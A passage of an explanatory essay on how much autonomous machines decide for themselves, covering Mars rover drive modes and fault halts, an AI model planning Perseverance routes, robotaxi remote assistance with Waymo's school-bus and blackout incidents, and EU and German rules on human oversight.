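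A change of goal enters the control system at a still deeper level. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, by Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, describes how such a change passes through 3T, a three-layer NASA control system. The top layer turns a goal into a partly ordered list of tasks. The middle layer breaks each task into steps and activates the control skills that carry them out. Those skills make up the bottom layer, reading sensors and driving hardware in a continuous loop. When the plan changes, the top layer sends a message to the middle one, which ends or replaces the current actions. The person doesn't have to know which skills are running, and the machine still works out how to reach the new goal. However, the change reaches the hardware only after two layers have processed it, so it is a poor way to prevent an imminent crash.

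### When stopping is dangerous

A car or a helicopter-like drone can often come to rest in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup controller may have to fly it in a safe circle. Hobbs and colleagues also describe spacecraft that retreat to a safe orbit. For these machines, a stop signal has to mean "go to a state you can safely stay in", and the machine must have the power and the software to get there.

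Dorais and colleagues describe a simulated spacecraft that has to slow down to enter orbit around Saturn. Its main engine overheats as the burn begins, and the control system shuts the engine down to protect the spacecraft. But without the burn the spacecraft will fly past Saturn, and it is too far from Earth to wait for instructions. The system starts a backup engine that it had already prepared, draws up a new plan and resumes the manoeuvre once the spacecraft has cooled. Shutting down the main engine was correct only because the system had a backup ready. Similarly, a car that stops on a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps going.

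### Giving control back

After a person or a backup controller returns control, the main controller may be working from old information. For example, a planner that chose a route before the takeover may still be following it from the car's old position. Designers can make the controller discard the old plan and sense the surroundings again before its commands reach the motors.

Designers also have to choose when the override gives control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which give control back as soon as the danger condition ends, from latched ones, which keep it until a separate release condition holds. An unlatched system can switch back and forth rapidly at the edge of the safe region, because the main controller steers the machine straight back towards the danger. This wears out motors and jolts passengers. Auto GCAS is latched and keeps control until the aircraft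 is on a collision-free course. Other systems need a person to act before normal operation resumes. For example, industrial machines under the US standard NFPA 79 need a reset to their initial state after a category 0 stop, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

In the humanoid robot trial, the filter had no way to recover on its own when the robot's tool crossed a boundary around the wrong switch. The tool reached a position where the filter could no longer calculate a safe movement, and the arm held still for 61 seconds until the operator asked for a manual return.

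### Adjustable autonomy

Dorais and colleagues were planning for crews on Mars, who would sometimes want to steer a rover themselves but would not always have time. They proposed adjustable autonomy, in which a machine can move between many levels of autonomy while it operates. A person, another system or the machine itself can change the level. The aim was to let people intervene as much as they liked but need to as rarely as possible.

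A machine's "level" of autonomy has been used to mean several things: how complex its commands are, how many of its subsystems it controls, how long it runs alone, and when it will override manual control. These can vary separately. A crew member might take over a rover's camera while the rover continues to drive itself. She might also steer the rover while its software prevents her from tipping it over or draining the battery it needs for communication. If overriding manual control counts as autonomy, a rover that blocks a harmful human command has more autonomy than one that obeys.

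Deep Space 1, a NASA probe scheduled for launch in October 1998, was to have four control settings. In the first, controllers on the ground would send it a fixed sequence of commands. In the second, they would send conditional commands and let the probe recover from faults itself. In the third, the probe would follow its own plan while also carrying out some commands from the ground. In the fourth, it would make and follow its plans alone.

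The hard part is deciding when to change levels. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, lists the requirements for safe switching between controllers: a region from which the machine can recover, enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching, and rules for returning control. If the new controller is a person, the lead time must also cover the time she needs to understand the situation. If the machine asks for help two seconds before a collision, she becomes responsible but probably has too little time to take control.

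### How well people take over

People are poor at watching for rare events. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in small jumps. They had to respond when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed roughly one double jump in six during the first half-hour and more than one in four after that.

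Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control from a self-driving car in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. Twenty-six people sat in a driving simulator while the car drove itself at 70 miles per hour and occasionally prompted them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and generally longer in runs where they also had another task to do. At that speed a car covers about 60 metres in the shortest of these times and about 800 in the longest. The drivers faced no danger and had no reason to hurry, so the longest times don't show how they would react in an emergency. But the spread matters to a designer, because a warning that gives the average driver enough time will come too late for some.

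Dorais and colleagues concluded that supervising an autonomous system should not require constant vigilance. Their design calls for conspicuous alerts about important events and easy access to the machine's current state and recent activity, so that a supervisor can catch up quickly. If a danger develops faster than a person can read a screen, neither measure helps, and the machine needs its own backup controller.

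### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can disregard, override or reverse an output. High-risk systems include some used in recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure. Overseers must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure. They must be able to understand the system's limits and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

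The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to driverless cars. The Act leaves them to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules, and lawmakers need only take requirements such as human oversight into account when they add to those rules.

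## How much does a Mars rover decide for itself?

An emergency stop on a factory robot takes effect within about a second. A radio command from Earth takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions. *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, by the AI company Anthropic, gives a one-way time of about 20 minutes at a distance of 362 million kilometres. At that distance, an operator would see a hazard 20 minutes late, and the rover would respond 20 minutes after that. Perseverance averages about 93 metres an hour when it picks its own path, so it would travel about 60 metres in those 40 minutes.

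People send a rover its instructions in batches. Before Curiosity shuts down for the night, it transmits its data, pictures and exact position, according to a description from the magazine *Science* quoted in BLDGBLOG's *Driving on Mars and the Theater of Machines*. Drivers put the position into a simulator and plan the next day's route, sometimes after a dry run with a duplicate rover on Earth, then transmit the whole day's itinerary. *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner* (Gaines, 2022) describes an example of a Martian day, or sol, for Perseverance. A sol is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. The rover receives its plan, makes some scientific observations, drives, photographs its new surroundings, transmits its data and goes to sleep.

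### One drive, step by step

On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, a record for a single sol. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team at JPL prepared for the drive. The team had the rover start as soon as its motors were warm and drive until as late in the day as possible. They used the slope of the ground to work out when the Sun would shine into the cameras. They also timed a mid-drive check of the rover's orientation, which relies on the Sun's position, so that the rover wouldn't have to wait for the Sun to sink.

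For a drive like this, people choose the waypoints and mark keep-out zones, which the rover must avoid. They limit how steeply it may tilt and how much its wheels may slip, and they set a time when the drive must end. The rover chooses the path between waypoints, and how far it gets before the time runs out depends partly on the detours it makes.

The current version of AutoNav, called ENav, selects the path. It looks up to 15 metres ahead for hazards, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). It then lists and ranks possible paths across its map of the terrain. Perseverance can't steer while rolling, so it moves in arcs of fixed curvature. In the simulations in *MLNav* (2022), the planner looked about 6 metres ahead and considered 1,694 candidate paths at each step.

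Even a highly ranked path must pass a safety check before the rover takes it. *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021) describes this check, called Approximate Clearance Evaluation, or ACE. ACE estimates the highest and lowest positions each wheel could be in on the ground along the path, then uses the worst combination to predict whether the path is safe. ENav submits its best-ranked paths to ACE first. If they all fail, it works through the rest of the list, which takes a lot of computing time.

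A simplified version of the rule shows how people's instructions enter the choice. Let *A* be the set of candidate paths, and let

*A*′ = {*p* in *A* | *p* avoids the keep-out zones, respects the tilt limit and passes ACE}.

The rover takes the best-ranked path in *A*′. If *A*′ is empty, it stops and reports that it has found no path. The waypoint affects the ranking, and the keep-out zones and tilt limit remove options, but no person picks the path.

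How much the rover decides depends on the terrain. In 2023 Perseverance crossed a boulder field nicknamed Snowdrift Peak. Planners mapped the general route and the rover worked out the details, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*. The planned route was a straight line of 520 metres with two stops at boulders, but the rover drove 759 metres, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars*. Much of the extra distance came from AutoNav steering around hazards too small to see in satellite images.

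ENav assesses terrain by its shape, but *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that wheels can slip on ground whose shape looks passable. People can make the same mistake. When Perseverance began to climb the rim of Jezero Crater in the autumn of 2024, the team expected an easy slope, but the soil gave the wheels very little grip and many drives ended early. The drivers tried going across the slope, driving backwards, and combining the two, until the rover reached firmer ground where rocks showed through.

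### What counts as autonomous driving

JPL said in December 2025 that more than 90 per cent of Perseverance's journey had "relied on autonomous driving". IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) puts the share at about 90 per cent up to October 2024, compared with 6.2 per cent for Curiosity. These figures count some driving as autonomous even though the rover had no choice of path.

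In *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025) count three kinds of driving that together made up 91 per cent of the rover's distance up to September 2024. The rover covered 75.08 per cent of its distance in AVOID_ALL mode, in which it finds its own way around hazards. It covered another 0.61 per cent in GUARDED mode, in which it follows a path from Earth but stops if it detects a hazard ahead. The other 15.31 per cent was UNGUARDED driving with terrain mapping switched on, in which the rover mapped the ground as it went but followed the path from Earth whatever the map showed.

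Maimone and colleagues give the shares up to 11 December 2025, when the rover had driven over 42.3 kilometres. (The published shares add up to slightly less than 100 per cent.)

| Drive mode | Who sets the path | What the rover does about a hazard on its map | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID_ALL | The rover, between waypoints | Drives around it | 75.28% |
| GUARDED | People | Stops | 0.61% |
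| UNGUARDED | People | Nothing, though other limits can still stop it | 23.42% |
| AVOID_KOZ | The rover, but only to avoid keep-out zones | Nothing | 0% |

So the rover has chosen its own local path for about three quarters of the distance. The 90 per cent figure reasonably measures how often its software examined the terrain. The earlier *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) carefully said that AutoNav had been used to "evaluate" 88 per cent of the first 17.7 kilometres. Even three quarters is a large change from earlier missions. The previous record for distance evaluated this way was 2.4 kilometres, which Opportunity accumulated over 14 years.

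How much a rover decides for itself also depends on limits that people set. Perseverance landed with software that limited its tilt to 16 degrees, a cautious figure based on how a test version of Curiosity had performed in pure sand. For two months in spring 2024, ENav could find no acceptable path through the slopes and rocks around the rover, so people guided it through by hand. The team then formed a group to revise the settings, and the rover later drove itself up slopes steeper than 20 degrees.

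Until recently, long drives were limited partly because the rover gradually lost track of its exact position. On 2 February 2026, after an autonomous drive of 159 metres, Perseverance located itself by comparing its pictures with a map made from orbit, which people had chosen and uploaded two months earlier. It accepts a position only if two runs of the calculation agree, normally to within 10 centimetres, because the processor it uses has some faulty memory. The first attempt failed on a memory error and the next two gave identical answers, so the software adopted the result without waiting for anyone on Earth.

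### Routes written by an AI model

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, generated the waypoints for Perseverance's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025. Using orbital images and terrain slope data, it built a path in ten-metre segments, then criticised the draft and revised it. It wrote the commands in the markup language that the rover's drivers use. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

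JPL's check of the commands on a virtual copy of the rover covered more than 500,000 variables. JPL describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", but Anthropic says the drivers made minor changes when they reviewed it. Pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. Both accounts can be true if JPL meant only the first draft. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, reports that engineers expect to halve their planning time, but this is an estimate from two drives.

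In these drives, a language model chose the waypoints, and people on Earth checked the route instead of drawing it. The rover itself was no more autonomous than before, because it still received its waypoints from Earth and AutoNav still steered between them.

### Choosing rocks and rearranging the day

Perseverance also makes some choices about science. A program called AEGIS finds rocks in the rover's pictures, measures features such as their size and brightness, and ranks the rocks by criteria that scientists set in advance. It can then aim an instrument at the top-ranked rock, often before anyone on Earth has seen the place. According to the profile that BLDGBLOG quotes, engineers preparing this kind of software for Curiosity wanted the rover to stop during a long drive and analyse a rock with its laser "without any prompting from Earth".

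The rover used to have much less freedom to decide when to do its work each day. Operators had to predict how long each activity would take and how much energy it would use, then add generous margins. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes the onboard planner that took over this scheduling on 5 October 2023. People still send a list of activities with their constraints, but the rover works out when to wake, when to warm its motors and instruments, and when to start each activity.

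*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) lists the events that trigger a new schedule, including waking up, an activity ending earlier or later than expected, and an activity failing. If the day is warmer than predicted, for instance, the rover can save energy by starting to heat an instrument later. Operators may also mark activities as optional, to be done only if resources are left over. In a sample of more than 300 sols, the rover completed 96 per cent of these, which added about 7.7 per cent to its work.

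By 25 September 2025 the planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols, so a plan often had to last more than one sol. It had run its scheduling calculation 10,688 times, or about 16 times per sol. The planner mostly decides when to do activities and, if they are optional, whether to do them. It can't add an activity that nobody requested. Operators can fix the start time of one activity and leave that of another open, which makes this a form of adjustable autonomy.

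### When the rover stops itself

Fault protection is the part of a spacecraft's software that halts or blocks an activity when a measurement exceeds a limit. Verma and colleagues use "fault" for any interruption of a driving command already under way. Many faults are routine. The team expects every AutoNav drive to end in one because the time limit cuts the drive off, and a stop for lack of a safe path usually means the software worked as intended. The rover can also block an activity before it begins, and Chien lists vetoed activities among the events that trigger rescheduling.

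Such a halt overrides the operators in a simple sense, since they ordered a movement and the rover didn't complete it. On 2 December 2021, the robotic arm was leaving its stowed position when a sideways force exceeded the limit by one newton, about the weight of a small apple on Earth, and the arm stopped. Engineers found that the force varied with temperature and the rover's tilt, and they raised the limit because it had allowed too little for either. After similar halts in 2024, they calculated special limits for stowing and unstowing the arm.

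Operators sometimes count on the rover to override them. In July 2025, scientists wanted to grind a patch on a small rock that was likely to turn under the drill. Engineers concluded that the worst outcome would be a fault, not damage to the rover. The rock started to move, and the arm halted when it lost its grip on the rock, but the drill had already ground deep enough for the scientists to use the patch.

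The clearest case of people overruling a rover's decision to stop came at the top of the crater rim in late 2024. The ground there had too few features for visual odometry, which tracks movement by comparing pictures. On two drives in late November, the rover stopped itself after visual odometry failed repeatedly, the second time after 21 failures in 50 metres.

For the next drive, on 3 December, the rover's planners disabled the standard protection and sent their own check, which required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 metres. They thought this was safe because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have turned through 20 metres without moving it forward, and because the ground had so far been firm. Visual odometry kept failing for the first 26 metres, but the rover continued driving until it reached ground with more features, where the system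 worked normally again.

With the old setting, the rover would probably have stopped a third time. The radioed commands therefore changed how it responded to its own measurements, though nobody intervened while it was moving. At this distance, when a rover stops and its operators want it to continue, getting it moving again takes days.

The November halts are better described as an earlier instruction from people blocking a later one than as the machine's judgement against the team's. Engineers had written the rule and chosen the limit. The rover took the measurement that triggered the rule, and only the rover had that evidence at the time. The halts resemble the override inside Brooks's robot, where one part of the machine blocked another, except that the team could rewrite the rover's blocking rule by the next drive.

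### A waypoint, an abort and an upload

The tests for external and internal determination give different results for the commands that people send to Mars. In AVOID_ALL mode, people might send the rover a waypoint 100 metres away. If ENav decided differently with the same waypoint, the wheels would follow a different path, so the path is internally determined. The destination is externally determined because ENav can't choose another one. In UNGUARDED mode, the same waypoint comes with a path that the rover follows regardless of its map, so the path is externally determined too.

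A command to abort would end the drive whichever path ENav had selected, so the stop would be externally determined. But if the signal took 22 minutes to arrive, the rover would drive about another 34 metres first, and the operator would have based the command on pictures at least 22 minutes old. The time limit also ends the drive whatever ENav has selected, but without the delay. Although the rover's own clock triggers it, the operators chose the moment when they wrote the plan. A halt because ENav found no safe path would look the same in a photograph of the parked rover, but in that case the rover would have continued if ENav had found one.

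After a software upload, a rover still makes its own choices, but the rule it uses to make them has changed, as with an update to a driverless car. Perseverance started using a new version of its driving software on 8 August 2025, with 14 changes, 12 of them to ENav.

A rover's behaviour doesn't always change as soon as new software is uploaded. JPL's test rover on Earth was missing some motors, which had been taken for durability tests, so the team couldn't finish testing the new functions in time. The project sent the software anyway with the untested functions switched off, so they didn't affect the rover's behaviour on Mars until someone changed a setting.

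### Who controls the rover?

Muszynski concluded that everyone and no one on the team controls a Mars rover. He compared the project to an ant hill. No engineer could design, build and operate a rover alone, just as no single ant is clever or strong enough to build a hill. He called Perseverance "an extension of the minds" of the people who had worked on it.

The sociologist Janet Vertesi, who studies NASA's robotic spacecraft teams, reaches a similar view in The Space Review's *NASA's Mars rovers could inspire a more ethical future for AI*. She argues that a robot's growing abilities need not replace those of people. A rover's cameras can record infrared light that human eyes can't see, but its software can't turn the images into a scientific finding, because that takes discussion among experts. She uses the term "mixed autonomy" for arrangements in which people and robots act in the same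 system and influence each other. People can also become strongly attached to the robots, and she saw engineers in tears when dust storms threatened the rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

Vertesi's account is convincing about how the work gets done over months, and it fits the events on the crater rim, where neither the rover nor the team could have made the crossing alone. It is less useful for a single movement. Treating the rover and team as one agent leaves no way to say which of them chose to go left around a boulder, although one can usually tell from the drive mode and the command log.

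BLDGBLOG describes the rover in two other ways, and neither fits Perseverance well. It calls the rover a "wheeled marionette", which describes UNGUARDED driving but not the three quarters of the distance in which the rover picked its own way. It also describes a future in which drivers on Earth push "placebo buttons" while the machine acts on its own. But Perseverance's drivers were still deciding whether it would move at all in December 2024, when they switched off a safety check.

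## Who is driving when a remote operator helps a driverless car?

The people who help a robotaxi remotely watch the street almost live, and their answers can change the car's movement within seconds, while the people who direct a Mars rover may wait hours to see what a command did. Almost every company with driverless cars on American roads says that its remote helpers do not drive. The claim matters legally because legislators wrote most traffic law for a human driver and gave that driver most of the duties.

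### What the industry counts as driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the vocabulary that companies and regulators use. The April 2021 edition of its document J3016 starts from the "dynamic driving task". This covers everything a driver does in real time, such as steering, braking, watching the road and deciding when to change lanes, but not choosing the destination.

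SAE distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance by who performs the driving task. A remote driver performs all or part of it in real time, while a vehicle that receives assistance still performs all of it. SAE also counts help as remote assistance only when a driverless vehicle has met a situation it cannot manage.

A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Either a person or the automated system can bring the vehicle to this state. A car can meet the definition by pulling off the road or, if it can do no better, by stopping in its lane.

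One of SAE's examples of remote assistance is similar to the traffic cone case. A level 4 car meets unannounced roadworks and can't find a way round, so a remote operator gives it a new path to follow. SAE counts this as assistance because the software steers and brakes along the path, even if the car has no choice of route.

### One request for help

Waymo's cars initiate requests for remote help. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, the software contacts remote staff when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". This is broader than SAE's definition, which mentions only situations the system cannot manage.

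A computer system assigns each request to a free agent from a pool, choosing one who has passed a test for that type of question. Agents don't watch particular cars between requests. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time an agent needs to look at the scene. The software keeps driving in the meantime, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers.

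Remote agents see different information at different companies. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, they see what the car's sensors have detected and the software's planned next action. Motional's agents see views from the outside cameras and sensors but have no access to the cabin. Agents handle questions ranging from whether a passenger has left the car dirty to how the car should get round an obstacle. They may answer yes or no, approve a plan, or suggest a path.

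The software then checks the answer against what its sensors detect at that moment. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. In the case of the cyclist, Waymo's car waited for the road to clear and backed up to make space. The agent proposed that the car rejoin the traffic, and it did. After each exchange, the agent returns to the pool and the company keeps a record.

Interiano told Markey that an Aurora truck whose request for help went unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. If Motional's staff can't solve a problem remotely, the car stays in a minimal risk condition and the company may send someone to it.

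Remote operators sometimes do more than answer a car's questions. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The software presumably still steered, but the agent decided where the car should go.

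### A wrong answer at a school bus

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car approached a school bus on a street in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence of events, which the agency describes as preliminary.

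The Waymo car was the first vehicle travelling in its direction to stop. It then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The software could have rejected the answer, but that ability was of little use here. It had requested a fact it needed, so it presumably had little evidence of its own to check the answer against. Checking against the sensors protects people best when the sensors can detect the danger, as when a car rejects a path because a cyclist is in the way. It helps less when the question is what a flashing light means or whether the law requires the car to wait.

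If the agent had answered "Yes", the car would probably have stayed where it was. If so, the answer was a difference-making cause of the car's moving off by List's test, although the software chose when to go and how fast. The Michigan agent didn't drive the car in SAE's sense, but settled the one question that determined whether the manoeuvre was legal. Cases like this give some support to the view of Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who calls such assistants drivers in a real sense. Both SAE and Koopman can be right about the same agent, because SAE's term describes who handles the controls and Koopman's describes who makes the decisions that matter for safety.

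Markey's staff asked whether the agent held an American driving licence, because about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. The agent in this case was in Michigan. Distance and foreign licences are reasonable subjects for regulation, but this case is not evidence that either causes mistakes.

### What the companies disclosed

The replies to Senator Edward J. Markey, dated between 17 February and 26 March 2026, are the fullest public account of these operations. The table combines them with follow-up answers that his office published. The delays are for a signal travelling one way between car and operator, and are typical values unless marked otherwise.

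| Company | Can remote staff steer the vehicle? | One-way delay | Where the staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given | US |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms; 500 at worst | US |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 back | US |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | US |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort | Not given | US |
| Waymo | No, apart from a 2 mph prompt | 150 ms in the US, 250 from abroad | US and the Philippines |
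| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | US |

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles. The real workload could be lighter, because some of the fleet is always parked, or heavier, because some agents belong to a senior team that deals with collisions and the police. This ratio would be impossible if each car needed its own agent to drive it, or even to watch it. It supports Waymo's claim that the software does nearly all the driving, but it doesn't show how often the software needs help.

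Waymo says the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its remote operations in 2025, partly to check whether its agents' work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. The hardest case for that definition is Waymo's tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. Waymo presents the tool as a prompt to its software, but one could also call it remote driving with very few controls, because a person starts a specific movement that the software hadn't selected.

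Tesla openly uses the word "control". Its operators may advise the car, change its path or destination, and make it move a short distance forwards or backwards. If that fails, they may drive it themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla's letter is slightly inconsistent about when they may take over, with one answer setting a limit of 2 miles per hour and another requiring the car to be stationary. The car must also confirm that the connection is good and its own systems are working properly.

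Tesla lets remote operators drive its cars so that they can move one out of a bad position without waiting for somebody to reach it. Aurora designed its trucks so that nobody can steer them remotely, partly to prevent an intruder who breaks into the company's systems from doing so. But without remote driving, a company depends on people at the roadside when its software gets stuck.

All seven companies declined to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo said only that requests per mile had fallen "materially". Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. These figures show that the cars have become better at handling one kind of problem, but because they are shares of an unknown total, they don't show whether the cars need less help overall.

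Waymo and May Mobility also withheld their internal policies and any lists of incidents involving remote staff. Waymo called its ratio of operators to vehicles confidential, although anyone can estimate it from the two numbers it published. The missing lists matter more, because without them, or the frequency of interventions, outsiders can't calculate how often advice goes wrong. Waymo replied five weeks after the school bus incident, and the public learned of the agent's wrong answer from the NTSB two weeks after that. Motional, by contrast, said that its remote staff had played no part in any crash or near miss.

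### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a junction with dark signals as one where every driver has to stop before proceeding. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published by Waymo, explains that a car could also ask Waymo's remote staff to confirm that it was making the safest choice. The company had set up these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked during smaller outages.

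The cars mostly managed for the first few hours, but the lights stayed off into the evening and the cars kept reaching dark junctions. Chinmay Jain, a director of product at Waymo, told a city hearing in March 2026 that more and more cars sent requests, answers took longer than usual, and some cars stood still at junctions while they waited, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Torres (2025) described videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

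A simple calculation shows how suddenly a queue of this kind can form. Waymo has not published the rates, so the figures here are only an illustration. If 70 agents each need 20 seconds per answer, they can answer at most

70 × (60 / 20) = 210 requests a minute.

The agents can answer 210 requests a minute. As long as fewer arrive, a car waits only briefly. If 240 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 14 minutes it has reached 420, and a car that sends a new request waits two minutes for its turn. In practice the growth would slow down, because a waiting car doesn't send further requests. If the agents needed 17 seconds per request instead of 20, they could answer about 247 a minute, and no lasting backlog would form.

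Waymo plans its staffing from records of requests by city, time of day and expected mileage. Such forecasts work well when cars get into difficulty independently of each other, as when one car meets a blocked lane. The blackout instead gave hundreds of cars, all running similar software, the same reason to request help at the same time.

Waymo stopped its service at about 5:55 in the evening, according to its filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that licenses robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 per cent of them ended when the car drove on. A company spokesperson said that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area between noon and 11 at night, which makes about two long stops per car on average. Some reports mistook the stops for more than 1,500 stranded cars.

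The remaining stops number fewer than 64, close to the 62 times Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks collected a car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports those 62 collections and two more cases in which the police, fire or ambulance services had to move a car themselves. These counts understate the effect on the city. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the blackout.

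City staff couldn't easily order the cars out of the way either. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor got through faster by contacting the company's executives. A deputy fire chief told the hearing that firefighters could ask a remote operator to move a car, but that they couldn't always reach one and the operator sometimes couldn't move the car. The queue delayed both the permissions the cars were waiting for and the city's attempts to override the cars.

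### The cost of waiting for permission

Nobody decided that the cars should block the junctions. As far as Waymo has reported, no agent refused a request. The cars had not necessarily given up their trips either, so they may not have been in a minimal risk condition. But when a car waits for approval before moving, a delayed answer has the same effect as a refusal. The software may have already chosen to cross, but the car still needed approval from a person who hadn't yet looked at the request.

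That same day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. This suggests that many of the delayed cars could also have crossed without help, but it doesn't prove it, because the cars that asked may have been at harder junctions. A five-second confirmation is a safeguard that barely delays a single car, but when hundreds of cars request one at once, the resulting delays can be hazardous.

Koopman, quoted in Fortune (2025), called this an "operational management failure" and said the cars' software was apparently not at fault. That description fits the staffing and the late decision to suspend the service. Waymo's managers said they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company had been too optimistic about when electricity would return. But the software was designed so that the cars needed to ask for help. Engineers who make a car depend on a person's answer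 have to consider how many people will be available on the worst day.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University thought the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote operators. Koopman wanted regulators to demand proof that a fleet could cope with an earthquake. That would be a harder test than a blackout, since an earthquake could damage the roads and the mobile network together, so cars would need more help while fewer of them could reach a remote operator.

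Waymo responded mainly by reducing its cars' need for remote help. It sent the whole fleet an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the notation used earlier, Waymo changed the policy π and the information in *x*, which moved some authority from the agents back to the software. It also revised its emergency procedures, trained more hotline staff and introduced a way of ranking urgent problems. At the hearing, its managers said they could add remote staff when demand rose, but gave no numbers.

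They also wouldn't commit to connecting the city's warnings about emergency areas to the cars' software. Earlier, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company refused to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret. The filing with the figure of 1,593 came after a judge pressed the company.

The school bus incident does not clearly support having cars request help less often. Although the car had stopped correctly and the staff member made the mistake, the software had been uncertain, and a better answer would have kept the car within the law. Waymo had already recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because cars were passing school buses. Before a company stops its cars from requesting help in a given situation, it has to be confident that the software handles that situation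 at least as well as the staff did.

### Germany: a supervisor who doesn't drive

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have a *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the automated driving function and approve manoeuvres but needn't watch the vehicle all the time. The Act doesn't treat the supervisor as the driver, so the vehicle has no driver while it drives itself.

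The Act sets out a procedure for when the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. For example, a lorry may have broken down in front of it, and it can't legally cross a solid white line to get past. The vehicle must first put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes manoeuvres and sends the supervisor enough data to judge them. The supervisor may approve one only if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger traffic.

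The Act also lets a supervisor specify a manoeuvre. The vehicle must check it and, if carrying it out would endanger anyone, must refuse and remain in or return to a minimal risk condition. German law thus requires what Waymo describes as a feature of its software. The supervisor can also switch off the driving function, in which case the vehicle may choose how to stop safely but may not refuse to stop.

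The German definition of a minimal risk condition is also stricter than SAE's. The vehicle has to stop in the safest place possible and switch on its hazard lights, with proper regard for the traffic around it. A car that stopped in the middle of a junction when it could have reached the kerb would probably not meet this definition. The approval procedure applies when the vehicle would otherwise have to break a rule, so a dark traffic light alone would not trigger it.

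A separate German ordinance, in effect since 1 December 2025, allows remote driving with official approval for a five-year trial period. A person at a control station steers the vehicle over a radio link and is legally its driver. German law therefore separates the two roles that Tesla gives to the same employee. A Tesla operator would resemble a technical supervisor while advising the car, but would become a driver when they took the controls and would need the approvals for remote driving.

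### The United Kingdom: control and monitoring

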